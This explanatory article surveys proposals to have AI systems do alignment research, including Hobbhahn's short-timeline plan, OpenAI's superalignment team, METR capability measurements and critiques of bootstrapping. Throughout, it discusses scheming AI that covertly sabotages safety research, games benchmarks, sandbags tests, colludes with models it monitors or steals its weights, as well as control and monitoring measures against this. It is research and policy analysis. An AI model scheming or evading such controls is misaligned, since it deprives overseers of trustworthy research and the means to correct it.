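# Using AI systems to do alignment research under short timelines

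## Hobbhahn's short timeline plan and OpenAI's superalignment proposal

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and to check that they do. Researchers develop training methods, write tests for dangerous behaviour, and build tools for inspecting what happens inside a model. Some AI developers hope to hand much of this work to automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that propose ideas, run experiments and report results.

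The main reason for using AI systems to do alignment research is a shortage of time. A short timeline is a forecast that AI able to replace a top AI researcher will arrive within a few years. If that is right, companies may build systems more capable than people before anyone has worked out how to keep them safe. AI that does research quickly could make up some of the lost time, but only if people can trust its results. The main worry is scheming, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues a goal its developers did not intend. A scheming AI could give its developers safety research that looks sound but leaves the next, more capable system unsafe.

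In 2023, OpenAI made the best-known proposal to build an automated alignment researcher. A year and a half later, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, asked what would have to be true for such an AI to help.

### A plan for AGI by 2027

*What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025) asks what safety plan Hobbhahn would give a company that is sure it will build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027. The company would carry out any plan he gave it that delayed it by no more than three months. By AGI he means roughly an AI that can replace a top researcher at a leading AI company with no loss in capability. Hobbhahn wrote the post largely because he thought the leading AI companies had published no plan detailed enough for outsiders to criticise. He presented his own plan as a rough draft that he hoped others would improve on.

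His median forecast, as of January 2025, ran as follows:

- **2024:** AI does machine-learning engineering tasks that take a person about 30 minutes fairly reliably. With strong elicitation, meaning a serious effort to draw out a model's best performance, it manages tasks of two to four hours.
- **2025:** AI reliably does engineering tasks of two to four hours. With strong elicitation it sometimes produces modest research, about the level of a workshop paper.
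- **2026:** AI reliably does eight-hour engineering tasks. With strong elicitation it sometimes does novel research that a top conference would accept.
- **2027:** AI can replace a top researcher at an AI company.
- **2028:** AI companies run between 10,000 and a million automated researchers, and AI can do nearly every knowledge-based job.

Hobbhahn gave three reasons to take these dates seriously. Progress since GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had been faster than most people expected. The companies themselves forecast similar dates, as did some people who had left them and so had less reason to exaggerate. He also saw no fundamental obstacle to scaling up the existing approach of large training runs followed by extensive reinforcement learning (training by reward). He acknowledged the objection that hardware limits might hold back AI systems that improve their own successors. He asked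 sceptics only to give the forecast more than about a 10% chance, which he thought was enough to require a plan.

### The 2026 forecast and METR's measurements

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes time horizons, the figures that come closest to testing the 2026 entry. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given probability, measured by how long a human expert needs for the task. METR times skilled professionals on each task, runs the agent several times on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

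On this measure, AI passed eight hours in early 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a METR employee, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had raised the longest horizon on METR's software tasks from about five hours to about twelve. She warned against taking the number literally, because METR had few tasks that long and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR then added harder tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. In March 2025, two months after Hobbhahn's post, the longest horizon had been about one hour.

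METR's figure of 27 hours is more than three times the eight in Hobbhahn's forecast, but it is for tasks on which AI succeeds half the time, while Hobbhahn wrote of tasks that AI does reliably. METR reports that an agent running GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had varied results on the rest. A manager who cannot tell in advance which third a task falls into cannot rely on the agent for it. METR also estimates a horizon for 80% success, but not for anything close to 99%, because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones would distort the result.

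METR's tasks are also tidier than research inside a company. They are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the people METR times start without background, much as a new hire would. Figures from OpenAI suggest that this difference matters a great deal. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help, which would put their 50% horizon on the company's own work at a few hours instead of a day or more. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. His benchmark figures are estimates derived from a general index of AI capability, so the exact ratios should be treated with some caution, but their direction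 agrees with METR's own warning that agents do worse on messier work.

The other half of the 2026 entry concerns novel research, on which METR's evidence is more limited. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two results on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither result rules out the occasional strong paper that Hobbhahn had in mind, but both tasks resemble deciding what a safety test should measure more than debugging does.

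AI has matched Hobbhahn's forecast, and probably exceeded it, on engineering work that a program can score. It is much more doubtful that AI reliably does a researcher's ordinary eight-hour tasks. Forecasters still take short timelines seriously. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) wrote in November that a METR study of AI's contribution to research had moved him strongly towards an earlier date for full automation of AI development.

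### The two minimum conditions

Hobbhahn names two things developers must achieve at a minimum. He expects catastrophe by default without them, though in discussion with readers he restated this as a level of risk humanity should clearly not accept.

The first condition is that the model weights are secure. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Hobbhahn asks for at least SL4, the fourth of five security levels in a RAND Corporation report, by the time an AI can replace a top researcher. RAND intended that level to withstand most ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers. If an outsider steals the weights, or the model copies itself to outside computers, the company's other safety measures lose most of their value, because nobody can ensure that whoever runs the copy applies them. Hobbhahn also wants companies to guard against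 insiders who might retrain the model without permission, and to protect the research secrets that would let a rival catch up.

The second condition is that the first AI to speed up alignment research greatly, say tenfold, is not *successfully* scheming. This holds if the AI has no hidden goal, or if it has one but its developers detect it and stop the AI from achieving it. Hobbhahn would therefore accept help from an AI whose motives remain uncertain, as long as the people running it could defeat it if it turned out to be scheming.

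If both conditions hold, he pictures one AGI project or a small handful, almost certainly in the United States, with government and military protection. The project keeps its best model internal and uses it mainly for alignment and other safety research. The model might compress 100 years of human safety research into less than one. People use the results to make sure that the next system is aligned, or at least under control, and that its weights stay secure. Hobbhahn calls this a "minimal stable solution".

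Hobbhahn gives the figure of a hundred years as an example and does not derive it. It is far more than the tenfold speed-up in his second condition would provide, since that would produce two and a half years' worth of work during the three-month delay his imagined company allows. A hundredfold speed-up would produce 25 years' worth in that time. To get a hundred years' worth at that rate, the company would have to keep most of its best AI on safety for about a year while its competitors continued to advance.

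The assumptions behind the plan are of two sorts. Most are deliberately pessimistic:

- Nobody makes a major breakthrough in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, or in scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. Researchers have only better versions of the tools they had in January 2025.
- Governments sign no major treaty, and neither the United States nor Britain passes far-reaching legislation.
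- AGI comes from the familiar kind of language model, which may by then no longer reason in words that people can follow.
- No developer is willing to stop racing.

If any of these assumptions is too pessimistic, the plan gets easier. Hobbhahn also lists several optimistic assumptions that he does not defend, and the plan gets harder if any of them is wrong. He assumes that company leaders are trustworthy enough to use their first AGI for safety research, that no war diverts the project, and that no foreign government sabotages its training runs. The assumption about leaders matters a great deal because they could instead use the same AI to speed up the development of its successor. One reader commented on the post that by assuming governments would not act, Hobbhahn had left out all the work that might make them act.

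### The two layers of measures

Hobbhahn sorts his measures into two layers and considers a plan unacceptable if it lacks the first. In the first layer, he wants developers to keep a model's chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces before it acts) readable and true to its real reasons, even if this doubles the cost of ordinary use and multiplies the cost of high-stakes use by five. While the chain of thought stays readable, the main defence is close monitoring of reasoning and actions. Otherwise, the main defence is control, in which developers assume that the model is scheming and limit the harm it could do. The rest of the first layer is research into how and when scheming arises, tests of whether the monitoring and control work, and strong physical and computer security. The second layer contains better alignment training, continued work on interpretability and scalable oversight,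 openness about each company's safety reasoning, and a culture that puts safety first. It also includes a suggestion that human researchers might spend the remaining time writing a hundred project proposals for AI to carry out later. Hobbhahn returned to the subject in a later post on automating safety work.

Hobbhahn acknowledges the plan's weaknesses. It sets no figure for acceptable risk, so nobody can calculate whether the measures are enough. It combines several defences without evidence that they fail in different circumstances, and two monitors that miss the same behaviour are little better than one. It may also be inconsistent, since a company that refuses a fourth month of delay might also refuse to spend more on keeping models' reasoning readable. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing in September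 2026 that the company's ability to rely on monitoring this reasoning, known as the chain of thought, is "progressively diminishing". Hobbhahn anticipated this possibility, and his plan would then rely mainly on control.

### OpenAI's superalignment team and its later goals

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of solving, within four years, the problem of how to ensure that AI much smarter than people follows human intent. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company bought more.

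Developers at the time trained models largely on human judgements of their answers, but people cannot reliably judge the work of a system much smarter than they are. OpenAI therefore proposed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on a vast amount of computing power, and use its work to align more capable systems step by step. Leike explained the plan that month in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The interview's introduction adds that the first automated researcher has to be trustworthy.

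OpenAI's proposal had three stages. The team would first develop a training method that works on tasks people find hard to evaluate, using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems. It would then validate the model by automating the search for bad behaviour and for worrying features inside the model. Last, it would test the whole process by deliberately training some misaligned models and confirming that its techniques caught the worst of them. In a footnote, OpenAI said that solving the problem included producing evidence and arguments that would convince other researchers in machine learning and safety that it had been solved.

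The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its remaining members across other groups. As he left, Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

OpenAI kept the aim of automating research after the team ended, and widened its scope. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a deadline of September 2026 for an AI research assistant at the level of an intern and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, reported that the company had reached the first goal by its own measurements. It defines a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher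 a few days. The 2028 researcher, as Kahn describes it, would set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. The 2028 deadline is within about a year of the date in Hobbhahn's forecast.

The automated researcher OpenAI planned in 2023 was meant only for alignment, which is now one of several uses. The company wants a system that advances AI in general and notes that it "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". In the same post, OpenAI concedes that it does not yet know how to get safely to aligned, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little human help. It promises to slow or stop if it cannot make a system safe enough, and Pachocki called that same weekend for voluntary slowdowns across the industry.

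OpenAI in 2023 and Hobbhahn in 2025 both expected an AI of roughly human level to come first and do the research that makes more capable systems safe. OpenAI set out to build that AI, made proving its alignment a stage of the project, and counted on having four years and scientific breakthroughs. Hobbhahn expects companies to build it regardless of what anyone advises. He allows three months, assumes no breakthroughs, and asks what must be true before people rely on the AI.

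The difference matters most if the tests are inconclusive. Under OpenAI's 2023 plan, an AI that failed validation would leave the company without the automated researcher that the rest of the plan depended on. Hobbhahn would let developers use such an AI under close monitoring. Monitoring and control can stop it from stealing its own weights or sabotaging a training run. They give much less assurance about its research, because a subtle flaw in a safety result does harm only after people have accepted the result and built the next system on it.

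## The case for having AI do alignment research

People who want AI to do alignment research accept that flawed results could slip through, but they argue that relying on human researchers alone is riskier because there are too few of them to finish in time. Hobbhahn made this case in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (April 2025), where "AI safety work" includes monitoring, control and computer security as well as alignment research. He argues that AI will eventually have to do some of this work, and perhaps most of it, because safety already gets less attention than making AI more capable, AI will take over the capability work in any case, and people will struggle to make superhuman systems safe without AI's help.

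In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI speeds up the development of more capable AI, and in the other it speeds up the work of making AI safe. If AI drives the first loop while safety work still depends on human labor, safety falls behind, unless the problem turns out to need little work or developers restrain capability development. Carlsmith supports such restraint but doubts that a long global pause is achievable. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) gives the same reason for automating alignment research, so that it can keep pace with capability work.

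Hobbhahn mainly argues that the work should start with the AI already available. He thinks that a period of three months to three years might largely determine whether AI turns out well or badly, and that some preparations will take a long time however capable the AI is. Companies need months or years to improve physical security or change their habits, and safety teams have to secure a share of computing power just when everyone wants it. Delay also makes the next system less safe than it would have been if its predecessor had done the safety work it was capable of.

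### Why "solve alignment" is a bad instruction

Hobbhahn rejects the simplest version of the idea, in which a company builds an AI that can replace a top researcher and asks it to "solve alignment". The company would need a reason to trust the AI before giving it so much influence. The request is also too vague, and the AI would be more likely to produce what people want if it were given a more specific problem. Finally, the AI might return a plan so complicated that nobody could tell whether it was good, unless people had already thought hard about how to judge one.

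Hobbhahn divides the automation of safety work into pipeline automation and research automation. In pipeline automation, AI carries out a procedure that people designed, adapting it somewhat to circumstances. In research automation, AI also supplies ideas and tests them. In 2025 he thought AI could already run many useful safety pipelines, but he was much more sceptical that it could do research.

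His most detailed example is the building of evaluations, the tests developers use to find out what a model can do or tends to do. Anthropic researchers had shown in 2022 that language models could write large sets of simple test questions. Hobbhahn would extend this in four steps:

1. AI builds more complex tests, which place a model in a realistic environment and let it act, instead of asking it short questions.
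2. People pass on more of their expertise, for example by giving the AI good evaluations to imitate or training it further on them.
3. Agents continually build and improve test environments to fit a general description, and make many of the design decisions. People still do the threat modelling, which means working out what dangers to test for. Hobbhahn imagines a million complex scenarios, with agents improving them around the clock.
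4. The agents do the threat modelling too.

Hobbhahn thinks building evaluations is a narrower skill than AI research. Specialised systems might therefore maintain millions of good tests at least one generation before AI can automate AI research. A weaker AI can write tests of how a stronger one tends to behave. It has more difficulty writing tests of what the stronger one can do, though it might still set problems that it can check but not solve. METR got unhelpful designs from models in 2026, which suggests that people still have to do much of the thinking in the later steps.

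Hobbhahn expects AI to help early with monitoring, where researchers can improve results by trying many small changes to a monitor's instructions or training data. He expects slower progress from AI on entirely new approaches to interpretability, because researchers have struggled for years to agree on how to judge them.

### What to prepare in advance

Hobbhahn expects human researchers to spend their time choosing projects and judging results once AI can do research. They may face thousands of proposals and have little time to understand each. He wants them to have already developed many measures that can withstand reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what it was meant to measure. He also wants people assigned to work out what strategy a deceptive AI might be using, since even good measures could fail against an AI that is trying to mislead the researchers.

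Written project proposals would give the AI a better-defined task than "solve alignment". When experiments become easy to run, choosing which ones to run matters more, so researchers in some fields might do better to write proposals now than to carry them out. Writing proposals in advance suits work that splits into many independent experiments better than work in which each result determines the next question.

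Hobbhahn also asks for methods that could turn more spending on computing, even a billion dollars' worth, into predictable improvements in safety. One candidate is to train a monitor against an AI that keeps looking for ways to get past it. He suggests testing such ideas with a grant of about $2.5 million, of which $400,000 would pay for a series of runs that double in cost from about $6,300 to $200,000. If the results kept improving at a steady rate, the funder would pay for larger runs. Otherwise, the funded organisation would close or try something else.

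The aim of this preparation is a system that developers can put a new model into as soon as they finish training it. They would first check that the model is not deliberately underperforming on tests, will not collude with the AI it is supposed to watch, and is not badly misaligned. They could then use it to monitor other models or search for their weaknesses. Hobbhahn expects AI as good as top human researchers to make almost all of this work obsolete. He would be satisfied with a head start of a few months or years, enough for each model to immediately help make the next one safer.

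### The bootstrapping argument

Bootstrapping is the idea that each AI system can help align a slightly stronger successor. Leike gave an early version in *alignment mvp* (2022), while he was at OpenAI. He argued that people may never be able to solve the whole alignment problem themselves, but they could aim for a "minimal viable product", an AI aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable AI. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try more things in parallel. Leike also finds it much easier to recognise a promising idea than to think of one, so the AI could generate a hundred ideas, or a million, and people could pick the best. One drawback is that the same AI might speed up capability research even more, though Leike thought AI would probably automate that research anyway.

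*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) sets out the process step by step, though it is critical of it. Many copies of one system, Agent N, work with human researchers on how to align the next, Agent N+1. They combine their evidence into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, and it joins the work on Agent N+2. The hope is that if each system is only a little more capable than the last, its predecessor will be able to do the research needed to align it.

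Like a proof by induction, the argument needs a trustworthy first system, and every step after it has to preserve that trustworthiness. If each step had an independent 2% chance of failing to do so, the chance of at least one failure in 20 steps would be about one in three. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) concentrates on the first system, as OpenAI's superalignment proposal did.

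Small steps matter because developers have to rely on an AI for work they cannot fully check. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes bootstrapping as a way to ensure that the tasks developers test an AI on are never drastically different from the tasks they rely on it for. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues also assume that capability will not jump suddenly, but they measure progress against computing power, research effort and data rather than time. If AI speeds up research, the steps could stay small but come faster and faster, leaving people less time to check each one.

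Carlsmith also argues that an AI that safely does alignment research as well as top human experts should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. If people could build an aligned superintelligence on their own, they could build the AI researcher first and then have its help. The AI researcher might also be possible to build even if an aligned superintelligence is not. Leike similarly argued in a 2022 post that if people cannot recognise a good alignment proposal even with AI's help, they could not safely adopt one from a human researcher either.

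Carlsmith points out a weakness in that comparison. People who judge a colleague's work usually have good reason to think the colleague is trying to get it right. They may have no such evidence about an AI, so they would need to check its work more thoroughly. An AI could still do most of the research while people review it and step in when they find a problem, and Carlsmith does not assume that people will stop checking.

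### Using checkable research to automate the rest

Carlsmith ranks research by how well people can check it. The easiest to check is what he calls "number-go-up" work, which is judged by whether a measurement improved. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) consider such work comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark, rather than a fallible person, determines whether a fix works. Carlsmith places normal science and mathematics next. In normal science, people ask whether an experiment was sound and whether a hypothesis predicts new results. Conceptual research, where people have to rely mainly on argument and judgement, is the hardest to check. His examples include philosophy, forecasting the distant future and some political debate, where disagreements can last for generations.

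The ranking depends on how people can check an idea, not on how original it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research because people could test it by experiment and mathematics. Much alignment research resembles normal science, and it has some advantages over biology or physics because researchers can inspect and alter every part of a model and run many experiments at computer speed. Other alignment research is conceptual. Examples include identifying new dangers and deciding whether a body of evidence shows that a system is safe.

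Carlsmith mainly argues that AI can first do a huge amount of the checkable research, and that people can then use the results to automate conceptual research. AI could run experiments on ways of helping people judge work beyond their own expertise. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reach the same results. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI helps people find them.

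AI could also study how models behave as tasks get harder. Suppose people can check physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third. They can train a model on the first level and see how well it does on the second, which gives them some evidence about the third. A scheming AI could defeat this test by behaving well only where people can check, so the method depends on detecting or preventing scheming.

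These experiments are less informative about the research that worries Carlsmith most, because philosophy and forecasting have fewer agreed answers to test against. He argues that philosophers often agree on whether an objection is strong even when they disagree on the larger question, and that researchers can test forecasting on events that happened after an AI's training data ends. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build the first trusted AI researcher without major conceptual advances, much as they could build an AI physicist without doing much physics. But he accepts that the decision to trust it is partly conceptual, so people would have to make at least one conceptual judgement without a trusted AI's help.

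Carlsmith thinks people have "a real shot" at safely using AI to do alignment research if they can do three things. They need to find adequate ways to check the research, especially the conceptual part. They need to prevent scheming or get safe and excellent research from a scheming AI, though he finds the second option "quite scary". They also need to provide enough time, data, computing power and staff.

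### Leike's case for a gradual transition

Leike, who had moved to Anthropic, returned to the subject in early 2026 in *Alignment is not solved*. He argues that people only need an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it even more than they trust themselves, so they do not need to align superintelligence directly. They could still read and understand its work because it would be working at a human level in their own field.

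He expects this AI to come from many small improvements to existing models, so that developers can improve their safeguards along the way. During 2025, Anthropic's model Claude went from writing little of the alignment team's research code to writing almost all of it. It also read most of the records of models' behaviour and ran standard experiments largely on its own. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

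Leike was also encouraged by progress in aligning models. In Anthropic's main measure, one AI tries to get a model to misbehave and another judges the result. By this measure, which Leike calls very imperfect, Anthropic's models became much better aligned between May and November 2025. This evidence comes from models whose work people can still understand. Leike accepts that many current methods will not work in the same way when people no longer can, and he calls that problem unsolved.

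Leike's team made little progress in 2025 on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. He counts automated alignment research among them. But researchers can measure progress in many parts of the field, and he suggests ways around the models' poor judgement in the rest. Models could try many ideas, discard the weak ones and repeat the most interesting experiments many times. He adds that his team spends only a small fraction of its time deciding which research is worth doing. Those decisions can still determine whether all the other work is useful. His approach can succeed only if people can understand the AI's work and finish aligning its successors before capabilities get too far ahead.

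Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, is less confident about the methods. In November, Patel (2026) reported in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. But Christiano has a similar hope, that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving.

### Cotton-Barratt's three types of work

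Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, argues that people should separately track the automation of three kinds of work. Empirical research means designing and running experiments once people have decided what to aim for. Conceptual research means working out what to aim for, including how to measure it. Direct work means making a particular AI system more aligned, for instance by checking its training data or supervising it during training.

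Cotton-Barratt expects empirical research to be the easiest to automate because it needs nearly the same skills as capability research, so he sees little reason to speed it up. He thinks it is more urgent to give automated researchers better things to measure. He counts benchmark design as conceptual work, even though the same people usually design benchmarks and do empirical research today. This makes Carlsmith's plan look harder to carry out, because running many experiments can improve how people check research only if somebody has first chosen good tests, and that choice is hard to check.

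Direct work might help even without good measures of alignment. Developers may be better at training an AI well than at measuring how aligned it is, in which case training it to score highly on their best alignment tests could make it less aligned. Cotton-Barratt imagines an extreme case in which an AI examines its own training and chooses changes that make it more aligned. This would work only if the AI already cared enough about being aligned and was honest enough with itself, and he warns that developers would find it hard to be confident of that at the start.

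Cotton-Barratt sees empirical and direct work mainly as ways of "not losing", or keeping AI safe enough to avoid catastrophe while people improve the automation of conceptual research. If AI could do conceptual research well, it could also prepare the other two kinds of work and judge how far to trust the results. He thinks alignment would then be approximately solved. Until then, existing methods might fail on any new generation of AI.

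## The case against, and the replies

### Trusting the first AI researcher

A scheming AI could sabotage the research meant to catch scheming, so its own results cannot justify trusting it. Bootstrapping, in which each AI system helps align the next, does not remove the problem, because every later system depends on the first.

The best reply is that developers can examine the first AI themselves, with help from weaker systems. An AI too limited to get past its developers' checks would meet Hobbhahn's condition of not *successfully* scheming, whatever its motives. This reply is only as good as the developers' evidence, some of which outsiders examined in 2026.

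In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour. It was less sure that its defences would prevent a catastrophe if a model did have such a flaw, calling this only "somewhat likely". It also acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than it believed. Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

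In October, METR published an outside assessment by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

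The limited ability of the July 2026 models is a good reason to trust them, but this reason weakens as models get better at research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

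The difficulty extends beyond one company. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on a company's alignment benchmarks, outsiders find it hard to tell whether training made it safer or taught it to game the benchmarks. So the reply works for models too weak to defeat their developers, but it does not yet cover an AI that could replace a top researcher.

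### Misleading research without scheming

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that even if developers could rule out scheming, automated research could still lead them to deploy a misaligned successor. They worry about research that looks convincing but contains errors nobody has noticed, leaving developers confident in an overall safety assessment that is wrong. They set aside sabotage and research that everyone knows has failed.

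Critics argue that progress in alignment is harder to measure than progress in capabilities. Nobody can safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause a disaster and wait to see what it does, so researchers have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models, or signals from inside a model. Somebody must then judge what a good result on the proxy implies about the behaviour that matters. Capability researchers, by contrast, can usually measure the thing they want to improve.

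Bowkis and colleagues call this judgement a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria for success, but some are easy to supervise. People reliably recognise a bus in a picture, even though they cannot specify exactly how. A task is hard to supervise if human judgement about it is systematically flawed, in which case additional reviewers may only repeat the mistake. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and they gave up this belief only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

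Physicists could tolerate that mistake because later work corrected it. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a similar one, since an overly optimistic assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous AI before anyone finds the error.

People still make most of the important judgements, but agents already make many small ones. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour decides what to look for, how to set up the test and how to interpret the result. Later, agents might also invent the measures, and a flaw in a measure would affect all the research that used it. People would then oversee the research as a funding body does, by reading reports on it.

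In 2023 the alignment researcher John Wentworth warned about this kind of arrangement, arguing that a client who cannot judge the work cannot safely outsource it. Hiring a second contractor to check the first does not solve the problem if the client cannot judge the checker either. Leike replies that people recognise good research more easily than they produce it. This is most plausible for the work Carlsmith ranks as easiest to check, and least plausible for conceptual research.

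Human researchers make hidden errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI errors may be harder to find:

- **Training for approval:** If developers train an AI on human feedback, it learns to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice. The mistakes that remain are mostly ones they miss.
- **Unfamiliar mistakes:** An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of a test to the model taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not look for it.
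- **Arguments beyond human understanding:** The case for trusting a superhuman AI might depend on concepts that people cannot follow.
- **Volume:** Agents produce research quickly, which puts reviewers under pressure to spend less time on each result.
- **Shared origins:** Copies of one model have the same weights and training data, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.

### How ten sound studies can mislead

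Shared mistakes matter most when someone combines many results into one assessment. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next AI is not scheming. All ten might assume the same theory of how models behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading, even though each reported its results correctly.

The effect can be large. Suppose a safe model has a 0.8 chance of passing each study, a scheming model has a 0.4 chance, and the developers initially think the two possibilities are equally likely. If ten studies are independent, a scheming model is (0.4/0.8)¹⁰, or 1/1,024, times as likely as a safe one to pass them all. Ten passes therefore leave about a 0.1% chance that the model is scheming.

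Suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten studies share a false assumption, and that in that case a scheming model also passes each study with probability 0.8. The ratio becomes 0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1, or about 0.101. Dividing this by 1.101 gives a 9.2% chance of scheming, roughly 90 times the first estimate. The other figures below use the same method.

| Evidence, if the model passes every study | Chance that it is scheming |
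|---|---:|
| Ten independent studies | 0.1% |
| Ten studies, one shared assumption with a 10% chance of being false | 9.2% |
| A hundred studies, the same shared assumption | 9.1% |
| Ten studies, one shared assumption with a 5% chance of being false | 4.8% |
| Two sets of five studies, each set with its own assumption, each with a 10% chance of being false | 1.6% |

Adding ninety more studies of the same kind barely reduces the risk. Halving the doubt about the assumption nearly halves the risk, and splitting the original ten studies between two unrelated assumptions reduces it much further. AI can easily produce more studies, but developers would gain more from studies that could fail for different reasons.

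To combine the studies' results, developers would first have to know which assumptions the studies share. Some are obvious, such as when two papers use the same technique, but others may be unknown. The pattern of shared assumptions can also change suddenly if a new model gains an ability that many earlier studies assumed it lacked. Developers could ask an agent to pick out a few key papers, which would be easier to combine, but they would then rely on the agent's judgement about which papers matter.

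### Two possible remedies

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers must train agents to do hard-to-supervise tasks reliably, and discuss two ways to do it. The first is generalisation, which means training an agent on a related task that people can score and relying on the skill to carry over. For example, researchers might want an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because they can check its predictions. But if those tests measure honesty badly, the agent could predict the results perfectly and still design bad experiments.

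To find out whether the skill had carried over, researchers would need either to judge the agent's designs, which they could not do reliably in the first place, or to have a theory that predicts how training generalises. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) considers a satisfactory theory unlikely soon, at least without help from more powerful AI. Developers might therefore need an AI's help to work out when they can trust it.

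The second remedy is scalable oversight, which can break a difficult judgement into easier ones. In a debate between two AIs, for instance, a person might have to judge only the point on which the whole argument depends. Some of the smaller questions will still require judgement, such as how well results from a weaker model apply to the next system. The method helps if each of these is easier than the original question, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

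The answers also have to be combined into a conclusion. Debate works best when that conclusion follows logically from its parts. A safety assessment, however, has to combine probabilities that depend on one another, and no existing method does this satisfactorily.

To test either remedy, researchers need difficult judgements whose correct answers somebody already knows. Like Carlsmith, Bowkis and colleagues suggest questions that experts can settle but non-experts cannot, and research completed after an AI's training data ends. They propose several experiments:

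- Give an agent the notes and code from a completed project, and compare how well it continues the work with how well people do.
- Ask agents to forecast sets of related events, to see whether they combine correlated evidence correctly.
- Have one team use an AI to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team uses AI to look for them.
- Ask an agent to produce a few new studies that capture what a large body of research found. A second agent then tries to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. If it succeeds, people have far fewer papers to check.

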